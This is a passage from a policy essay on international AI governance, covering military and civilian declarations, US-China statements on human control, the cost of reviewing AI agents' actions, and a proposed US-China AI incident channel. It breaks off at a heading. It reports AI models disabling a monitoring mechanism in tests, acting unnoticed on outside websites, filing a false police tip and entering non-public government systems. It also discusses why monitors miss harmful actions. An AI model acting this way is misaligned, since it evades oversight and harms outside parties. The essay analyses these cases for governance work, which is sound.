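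Some less ambitious practices may be easier to adopt. Argüello's *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026) applies ideas from nuclear security to armies. Nuclear operators keep track of what material they have, where it is and who controls it. Argüello wants armies to keep similar records of their models, including each version, supplier and update. Argüello also wants armies to delete a system's data and cancel its access credentials when they retire it, just as nuclear operators remain responsible for their waste.

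A health ministry that buys AI could do the same without revealing any secrets to other governments. Argüello acknowledges that the comparison has a limit when she warns against copying nuclear rules mechanically. Someone can copy a model without leaving the gap in an inventory that stolen uranium would leave.

### The case for keeping defence out

Combining the military and civilian efforts would involve governments' least open departments. Rosen observes that states do not want to be transparent about sensitive military and intelligence tools, and that outsiders can hardly verify whether an army used AI in a particular strike. Joint testing of civilian models depends on countries sharing their methods and results. If the same tests also covered military uses, defence ministries would have good reason to classify some of the tests.

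Military rivalry could also make governments less willing to sign anything. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but fear their adversaries will not accept them.

The UN's record gives this argument some support. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled the terms of the civilian panel and dialogue without a vote. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that three months later, five states, including the United States and Russia, voted against the resolution on military AI in committee. China's choices in 2023 also fit the argument, since it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on civilian AI but not the American declaration on military AI. However, DailyAI suspected that China objected more to who wrote the American declaration than to what it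 said. China had also endorsed the military text from The Hague earlier that year.

Excluding defence has not kept rivalry out of civilian talks. The United States did not attend the launch of the UN's civilian dialogue in September 2025. In November 2026 Russia proposed an AI governance resolution in a General Assembly committee. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the draft excluded military uses, and a Russian diplomat presented it as a choice for countries unwilling to let a few states and corporations dictate their digital future. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). This civilian text divided the UN far more than the military one had.

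The network of safety institutes is the best example of practical civilian cooperation, but it does not show that excluding defence brings rivals together. Its founders were mostly US allies and partners, who may cooperate well because they already trust one another. Many of them also share military secrets through other channels.

Governments have more to lose than to gain from merging the declarations, because a combined text would probably attract fewer signatures and most of the useful military practices can be adopted without it. A government could improve its testing or record-keeping on its own. It could also require its army to report serious flaws in commercial models to the national safety institute, which would deal with one of the worst effects of the legal wall without any rival's agreement.

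### Has any practice crossed over?

No civilian summit or safety institute has clearly adopted a practice from the military declarations. Red teaming began in the armed forces, but AI developers took it from computer security, where it was common long before the first of these summits.

Ideas have moved more visibly from civilian AI to military AI than in the other direction. The February 2023 version of the American declaration allowed armies to draw on safeguards designed for non-military AI. The A Coruña text uses several terms from civilian AI safety, such as loss of control, artificial general intelligence and interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. Its supporters have therefore accepted that armies face some of the same technical problems as civilian developers. But the shared terms do not show that any army has changed how it tests a model.

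Military and civilian AI specialists also had a chance to talk in person at the 2025 Paris summit. HCSS's *Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM)* mentions "Military Talks" held alongside it, and Bruun and colleagues note that the event also produced a separate declaration on human control of weapons. The organisers kept this declaration apart from the summit's main text.

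The clearest transfer of experience was within the military field. States chose Geneva for the UN's June 2026 discussions of military AI, apparently because diplomats there had learned about the subject during the long talks on autonomous weapons. The UN's civilian AI dialogue was due to meet there a month later, but its mandate excluded military AI.

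## Human control, from nuclear launch decisions to advanced AI

The United States and China have both said that people should stay in control of AI in military and civilian uses. Human control means that people make specified decisions themselves or can override a machine's. In 2024 the two countries' presidents applied this rule to one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. By late 2026 officials on both sides were using similar language about a much wider range of AI uses.

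### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. Both governments reported afterwards that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

That sentence followed a year of intermittent diplomacy. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed that their officials should discuss AI, and those talks took place in Geneva the following May. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, and American officials publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China seemed reluctant. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse the Seoul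 declaration on military AI, which used almost the same wording as the three allies' promise.

China may have found the Lima sentence easier to accept because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul wording also covers actions that inform that decision, such as analysing radar and satellite data to judge whether an attack has begun. This is an inference from the two texts, and Xi may simply have wanted a cordial last meeting with Biden, who left office two months later.

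The narrower wording leaves out a serious danger, which is that a leader can make the final decision and still depend on a machine for the facts. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he had no authority to launch anything. A government could give that job to an AI system without breaking the Lima sentence.

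The statement also does not define human control, provides no means of verification and has no legal force, and Russia was not part of it. On other weapons, the presidents said only that their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

### China's wider wording

Xi used a much broader version of the rule when he visited the White House on 24 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he told President Trump that the two countries should "maintain human control over AI technologies" and work together against misuse. At the arrival ceremony, he said AI development should also always be under human control. During the visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety.

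The Chinese phrase is older than the Lima statement. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, so Xi was probably repeating an established Chinese position on AI in general, not extending the nuclear rule to civilian AI. If so, the two similar rules have separate origins and are weak evidence that military norms transfer.

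Xi was also making a proposal, which Trump did not clearly accept. The headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. It is also unclear whether the two leaders agreed on a name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. In November, Chinese state media still called it artificial intelligence when reporting Xi's words. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government describes what both agreed.

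### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. A Reuters account of the interview, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways:

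- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". (SI is the Trump administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.)
- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The differences could matter a great deal in a war. If a general orders an offensive and sends out 500 drones that each choose their own targets, the operation satisfies the last version because a person launched it. The broadest version would require a person to be involved every time a drone selected a target. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who only receives a notice of each strike is arguably involved in it. Bessent runs the Treasury and was answering questions on television, so his wording may not reflect a careful choice by negotiators.

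The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. The article reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presents the remark about AI only as Xi's view. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times after Bessent's interview, reports Trump's statement that the two countries could establish safeguards for super intelligence together. It does not mention a military understanding either.

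Both governments did agree on a joint text that day, a short declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin. Xinhua published it in Beijing as *Full text* (2026), and the White House published it in Washington as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three leaders restated the old principle that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They could have repeated the Lima sentence, with Russia joining it, but the declaration does not mention AI.

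Bessent may still have been right about what the presidents said to each other. Leaders often agree in private on things their press offices leave out, and China's delegation at A Coruña had said in February that weapons should always remain under human control. Or Xi may have stated his general principle and the Americans took it as agreement on the military case. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in its headline that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

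| Occasion | What people should control | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in the same words |
| White House, September 2026 | AI technologies in general | China, as Xi's proposal |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Chinese account) | AI in general | China, as Xi's proposal |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (American account) | Military decisions, or only major operations | Bessent, as an agreement |

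Of these, only the narrow nuclear rule has matching accounts from both governments.

### Why the nuclear rule was easy to accept

The United States used nuclear weapons in war twice, in August 1945, and no country has done so since. Requiring a person to approve such a rare act does not slow an army's daily operations.

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and in China the authority lies with the top of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The two leaders who made the promise in Lima were therefore also responsible for carrying it out.

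Neither Biden nor Xi wanted to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Fear of a launch that no leader had ordered had also led Kennedy to put coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe. The Soviet Union automated more than the United States did, building a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. But it reportedly kept a few officers in a bunker to make the final decision. The rule that humans must control nuclear launches required no change from Biden or Xi. The lack of inspections was therefore tolerable, because neither side had much to gain by cheating.

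Some strategists would dispute this. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system based on AI. In 2022 the United States instead promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. But if warning times keep shrinking, a leader might come to see the rule as a real sacrifice, and the lack of verification would then matter more.

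### One launch order and ten thousand actions

Civilian AI systems are increasingly agents, models that carry out tasks by running programs, sending messages or buying things rather than only answering questions. An agent may take thousands of small actions a day, and each one adds to the work of approving them.

Suppose that authorising a nuclear launch occupies four people for fifteen minutes. That is one hour of work in total, for something that will probably never happen. Now suppose that a company runs a single agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, and that a person reviews each one for a minute:

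- 10,000 actions × 1 minute = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of review every day.
- 167 hours ÷ 8 hours per shift = about 21 reviewers at work each day.
- 167 hours × 7 days ÷ 40 hours per week = about 29 full-time staff, with no allowance for breaks, holidays or illness.

If the reviewers earn $30 an hour, the company pays about $5,000 a day, or $1.8 million a year, to supervise one agent. It would need about 29,000 reviewers for a thousand such agents.

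Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem of delay. If each action depends on the one before and has to wait a minute for approval, the agent can take at most 1,440 actions a day. To keep the agent at full speed, reviewers would have to check its work afterwards, when it might already have sent a payment or deleted a file.

The company could check a random sample instead. Reviewing one action in a hundred would take 100 minutes a day, but if one of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the sample would have a 1% chance of including it. The company would do better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments. If there were 30 of these a day, one person could spend ten minutes on each and finish in five hours. The company would then have to know in advance which kinds of action are dangerous. That is difficult when harm builds up from steps that each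 look harmless, as when an agent copies a customer database record by record.

Software can help find suspicious actions, but this shifts some of the control back to a machine. Suppose a monitoring program catches every harmful action but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, giving reviewers about 100 false alarms a day. If only one action a day were harmful, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The reviewers may well begin to approve everything without looking. The commenter who imagined an officer clicking through every target a machine proposed had the same worry about autonomous weapons.

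Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid the rule. Customers buy agents so they can stop doing the work themselves, and a developer that made its agents wait for approval would risk losing customers to a rival that did not. Biden and Xi faced no such pressure, since neither would have gained an advantage by letting a machine order a nuclear strike.

Advanced AI also lacks a short chain of command. One company may train the model, another may build a product with it, and a third may give the agent its instructions and passwords. None of them sees the whole system or takes orders from a president as an army does.

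The American position in Shenzhen reflects this difference. Bessent said Trump accepted human involvement in military decisions. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist whom Shen and Wang interviewed, thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Mandatory review of civilian agents could reduce that lead more than a rule about launching military operations, which would reduce it little.

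### Do military and civilian risks differ in kind?

Some people think the nuclear rule would not carry over to advanced AI even if cheaper oversight removed the obstacles of volume and expense, because human control addresses a different danger in each field.

In the nuclear case, the danger is that a government will choose to let a machine decide, so the government can prevent it by choosing not to. With a highly capable AI model, the people in charge may intend to keep control and still lose it, for example because they are too slow. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Its staff had the authority to stop the program but could not work out in time what was wrong.

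A model may also interfere with its own supervision. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o1 model, in artificial test scenarios, sometimes tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism that would have kept it from its assigned goal. A nuclear missile cannot disable its own controls. A government that promises to keep humans in control of such a model is partly predicting that safety methods will work, and it can make that promise honestly and still be wrong.

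Misuse raises the opposite difficulty, because a criminal who asks a model for help with a biological weapon is in full control of it. In the AsiaOne report, Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. If people direct those attacks, they do not break a rule that humans must be in charge. Xi listed the prevention of misuse separately in September, so China does not appear to think that human control would cover it.

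But the contrast depends heavily on using nuclear weapons to represent the military side. An army that uses AI agents to manage supplies or sort intelligence will also face thousands of small decisions a day, and its officers may also fail to notice when the software goes wrong. For loss of control, a better distinction might be between rare decisions that cannot be undone and frequent ones that mostly can.

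Some civilian AI decisions fall on the same side of that line as a nuclear launch. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall every copy. Letting an AI system train its successor without supervision, or giving it control of a power grid, could also be hard to reverse. Companies make such decisions far less often than agents take actions, and a handful of executives could approve them. If a company made 20 such decisions a year and each took ten people a full week, it would need 200 working weeks, or about four full-time staff. That is a small fraction of the staff the company in the earlier example would need to supervise one agent.

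A rule limited to these decisions would meet two of the conditions that helped in Lima, because the decisions are rare and the chain of command is short. It would sometimes lack the third, because companies competing to improve their models have strong reasons to automate the research. Approval also achieves little if the executive giving it does not understand what the model can do, which is a civilian version of the problem Petrov faced.

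### What a shared phrase is worth

Supporters of broad statements argue that such statements create an expectation that diplomats can make more specific later. Once two presidents have publicly endorsed human control, officials can ask what it requires, and a government that ignores it has to explain why, as the United States did when it refused to join the ban on land mines. The Geneva talks give this view some support, since diplomats there moved from general principles in 2019 to an agreed definition of autonomous weapons in 2026, though they did not agree on limits.

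Critics reply that a vague phrase lets each side claim agreement while meaning something different. An American official might take "human control" to mean that a person approves a strike, while a Chinese official could also include the state's power to direct what a civilian model may say. If the two governments don't define the term in writing, they can avoid discovering that they disagree, and both can present the meeting as a success.

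In Shenzhen, the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their statement has prompted a similar argument. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on those words in November 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The five established nuclear powers also repeated them in January 2022, but the following month Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the latest statement as a recycled vow. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, thought the reaffirmation was positive but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy", according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

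The 1987 treaty came out of detailed negotiations over missiles and inspections, which had begun before the 1985 summit, so the phrase alone cannot have produced it. The phrase may have helped by giving both leaders a public reason to support the talks. The Lima sentence could probably help in the same limited way. It is short, both governments published it, and officials could extend it to early warning systems without renegotiating the original agreement.

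The Shenzhen understanding has not reached that stage, because critics in the two countries have no common wording to hold their governments to. Trump and Xi could easily change this by publishing one sentence in both languages that defines a "major" operation and specifies whether a person must approve it or only know about it. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

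## The US-China channel for AI incidents

A shared phrase about human control does little to help an official whose country's AI system has just done something alarming abroad. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel, a standing line for governments to warn each other of serious AI-related events. Ruhl (2024) had suggested looking to the past for ways to reduce AI risks in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow built a hotline between their leaders, agreed on a list of nuclear accidents to report, and opened two offices to exchange routine notices.

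### How Washington and Moscow warned each other

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June, and it opened in August 1963. The line, nicknamed the "red telephone," linked a pair of teleprinters. Its designers preferred text because interpreters can mistranslate speech under pressure, and because a written message gives leaders time to think. Military officers and translators staffed the American terminal in the Pentagon around the clock, and operators tested the line every hour.

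No rule specified when to use the hotline, so American and Soviet leaders decided for themselves. They first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War in June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carrier aircraft flew towards the scene. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying there, so Soviet commanders did not have to guess.

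An agreement of September 1971 defined the triggers that the hotline lacked. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if this could create such a risk

Each also promised to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. Either side could ask about an unexplained nuclear incident, and they would send urgent messages over the hotline.

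Even with written triggers for notification, governments could keep quiet about an embarrassing mistake. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded exercise data into the live system. The story reached the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to protest. Lawyers could argue about whether the 1971 agreement covered the episode, since no real object had appeared, but Moscow had good reason to want to hear about it from Washington before the press reported it.

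The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in 1988, handle more routine business. The State Department runs the American centre and the defence ministry runs the one in Moscow. Duty officers staff both at all hours and send standard forms about missile launches, inspections and weapons movements. Under the New START treaty alone, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices. Sending so many messages keeps the staff in practice and makes an unusual one easier to recognise.

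A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket weeks after notifying Russia, but nobody passed the notice to the radar crews. The crews warned of a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was reportedly activated.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use one of these nuclear channels, the risk reduction centres, to send warnings about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to tell Moscow to stop interfering in the American election. The message got through, but it could not settle who had carried out the hacking. Russia gave a noncommittal reply and continued to deny responsibility.

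### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but Chinese leaders have often been hard to reach in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to speak to President Clinton for about a week. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane that then made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior officials. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and left calls from American military leaders unanswered. It refused another call during the Chinese balloon episode in February 2023.

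These failures stemmed mainly from different views of crisis communication, and had little to do with equipment. American officials tend to see crisis calls as a precaution that matters most when relations are bad. Chinese officials have often treated contact as dependent on good relations, and refusing it as a way to protest. Some Chinese analysts also worry that a reliable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

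Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. Their model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. In their view, such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But China cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024. A similar AI dialogue would probably survive a dispute over Taiwan, but it might be suspended for a year or more, perhaps when the two countries most needed it.

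### From Geneva to New York

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser to President Biden, and Seth Center of the State Department as the leaders of the American delegation. The Chinese delegation included the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, several economic and technology ministries, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

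Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. The governments also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had once been, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A warning line would need duty officers whose jobs were much more alike.

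Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the Geneva talks modest. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* noted that a Chinese press release in August 2024 pointed to a second round. But the two sides went more than two years without another official AI dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that the channel did not survive the change of American president. The hotline has outlasted many presidents, partly because permanent duty staff run it.

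Trump and Xi agreed to revive government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The subject then became more urgent when a Reuters report carried by ThePrint described swarms of AI agents that had acted on their own for months without anyone noticing. In one case, OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents.

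On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent described this as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese account of the meeting, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence and omits the proposal. Four days later China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

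Putting AI under the trade talks helps because Bessent and He already meet often, and the New York meeting was the eighth round of their consultations. But the same officials negotiate tariffs, and ThePrint reported that Washington wanted to use the AI talks to complain about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. If a trade dispute stops the meetings, work on the warning channel could stop too.

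### What the two texts promise

Each government published its own version of the agreement after the September summit. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
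| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning line | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese versions match almost clause for clause, except in what they call the technology. The channel therefore has a firmer basis than the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which only the American side has described as an agreement. The different names could still cause trouble if an American official later argued that a small, cheap model did not have to be reported because it was not "super".

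Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a commercial model malfunctioned inside a military system, officials would have to decide which channel to use.

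### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and ways of keeping human judgment in command, in the next stage, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human judgment. By then the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, or said who would staff the channel, what would trigger a message or what should happen after one.

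Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview on his return mentions neither a round of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had met, and there is no public sign that the channel is working. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

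This falls short of fairly modest hopes. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said a good first meeting would make the dialogue regular and give the two sides some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### Confidence building instead of arms control

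Lonergan compares the US-China agreement to Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the Incidents at Sea agreement. She argues that the US-China agreement is not arms control, since it includes no verification or enforcement and would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them. On this view, the channel succeeds if it makes each side less likely to misunderstand the other, even if both keep building more powerful models as fast as they can.

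She thinks the two countries have enough in common for this to be possible, since both worry about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. But China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. Chinese officials might therefore want to report a foreign chatbot that spreads criticism of the party, which American officials would not regard as a safety incident.

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and spoke at the same Brookings event as Sheehan, also rejected arms control as a framework for now. He thought the two governments saw the risks too differently and lacked the data to negotiate. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American companies. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks, and it opposes any drift towards enforceable limits. Like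 other confidence-building measures, the channel is easier for governments to accept because it is not binding, but this also means they can ignore it more easily.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The steady exchange of messages between the risk reduction centres supports their argument. Chan suggests an easy way to begin, "selective sharing", in which officials would first share limited information, including incidents that are already public, and add more over time.

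The main reason to doubt that this will be enough is China's habit of cutting contact in protest. Regular meetings did not keep the military lines open in 2022. Still, China would have less reason to suspend a technical desk that exchanges routine messages every week than a conversation between defence ministers, because few people would notice.

### A false tip, moved to China

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, an example of the kind of incident the channel would have to deal with. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, discloses such cases, in which Claude acted on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company. The tip was harmless and was marked as spam. But Anthropic took two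 months to detect and report it, and the police called that delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Suppose the website had belonged to the police in Shanghai and the channel had already been open. An American duty officer would have had nothing to send at first, because Anthropic did not yet know what its model had done. The company would have told the government two months later, and officials would then have needed, say, a week to confirm the facts, consult other agencies and agree on the wording. The warning would have reached Beijing after about 67 days. Sending it would have taken only a few minutes of that time, so a faster line would have made almost no difference.

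During those two months, the Chinese police would have a false statement about a murder and perhaps the internet address of an American data centre. They would most likely discard the tip, as happened in Philadelphia. If they investigated, they would learn little from the address, since a company testing a model, a criminal and an intelligence agency can all rent computers from the same provider.

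An Australian case is more worrying. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government service for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally, but if the model had entered a similar system in Beijing, Chinese officials could easily have taken it for espionage.

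Chinese scholars have raised this danger. Tsinghua CISS warns that one country could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche similarly warns that a technical event could look like an attack. He adds that the United States and China have no common understanding of how to respond to a warning.

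Secrecy would add delay. To explain the incident, American officials might have to reveal which model was involved, what the company was testing and how the model got around its restrictions. If it happened during work for the Pentagon, they might prefer to say nothing. Beijing would also have reason to doubt an honest explanation, because a government caught spying could blame a runaway AI agent too. The company's detailed logs would be more convincing but would also reveal more.

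The channel might work much better if China asked first. The 1971 agreement let either side ask about an unexplained incident, and the Chinese police could do the same as soon as they noticed something odd. If they supplied the time and the internet address, Anthropic could search its records for a match, perhaps within a day. China would have to reveal what it had noticed, and Anthropic would need to have kept the records, but nobody would have to wait for Anthropic to discover its own mistake.

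### What would make the channel useful

The two governments would first have to agree on what would trigger a notice, as Washington and Moscow did in 1971. They could require a government to give notice when an AI system, without its operator's intent, enters, alters or disables a computer system belonging to the other country's government, armed forces or essential services. The Australian case would qualify. The Philadelphia tip would not, since the model only filled in a public form, and the German website probably would not either unless it provided an essential service. This rule would leave out some disturbing events, but one that covered every odd thing an agent did would produce more messages than the staff could handle.

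Defined triggers do not help if the government never hears about the event. In the nuclear case, the armed forces owned the weapons and would usually know if one had gone missing. To learn of AI incidents, the US government has to depend on companies. California's law gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false police tip would be unlikely to count. The 15 days begin only when the company discovers the incident. A law meant to provide information for the channel would therefore have to require monitoring as well as reporting. If a company had to review its agents' actions on outside websites every week, the longest delay before detection would fall from two months to about seven days.

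Such a duty would require companies to keep and search large amounts of data, and they might fear lawsuits or bad publicity if their reports reached a foreign government. They would probably report more readily if the law let officials remove the company's name before passing on a warning. China's government has more direct power over its companies, but its officials may still not hear of failures promptly, because managers who expect punishment may hide them.

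A government that received prompt reports would also need people who could use them. The American team in Geneva depended on a presidential adviser, and the 2026 talks depend on a Treasury secretary who has many other responsibilities. A working channel needs a permanent office with staff on duty at night who can read a model's logs, reach the right engineer at each large developer and translate technical terms consistently. The State Department could house this office in its nuclear risk reduction centre, which already has duty officers and has handled cyber warnings, though AI experts would have to come from elsewhere.

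Drills would show whether all of this works. One Chinese scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* suggests joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. In a parallel exercise, the two countries could each work through the same invented incident at home and compare only the timings, which would reveal few secrets. For example, the organisers could plant signs of a fake intrusion in the records of one company in each country and measure how long the news took to reach the other capital. They could hold some drills when relations are tense, with a duty officer calling Beijing to check whether anyone answers.

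## Verification, from counting weapons to monitoring AI training

A drill can test whether a warning reaches the other capital, but not whether either government is keeping a promise about the AI it builds. Under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, inspectors can check compliance by weighing materials, counting weapons or visiting facilities. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses, and concluded that an agreement on AI would also need robust verification. Inspectors would find very little evidence of autonomous weapons but more of frontier model training, at least for now.

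### How inspectors catch cheating

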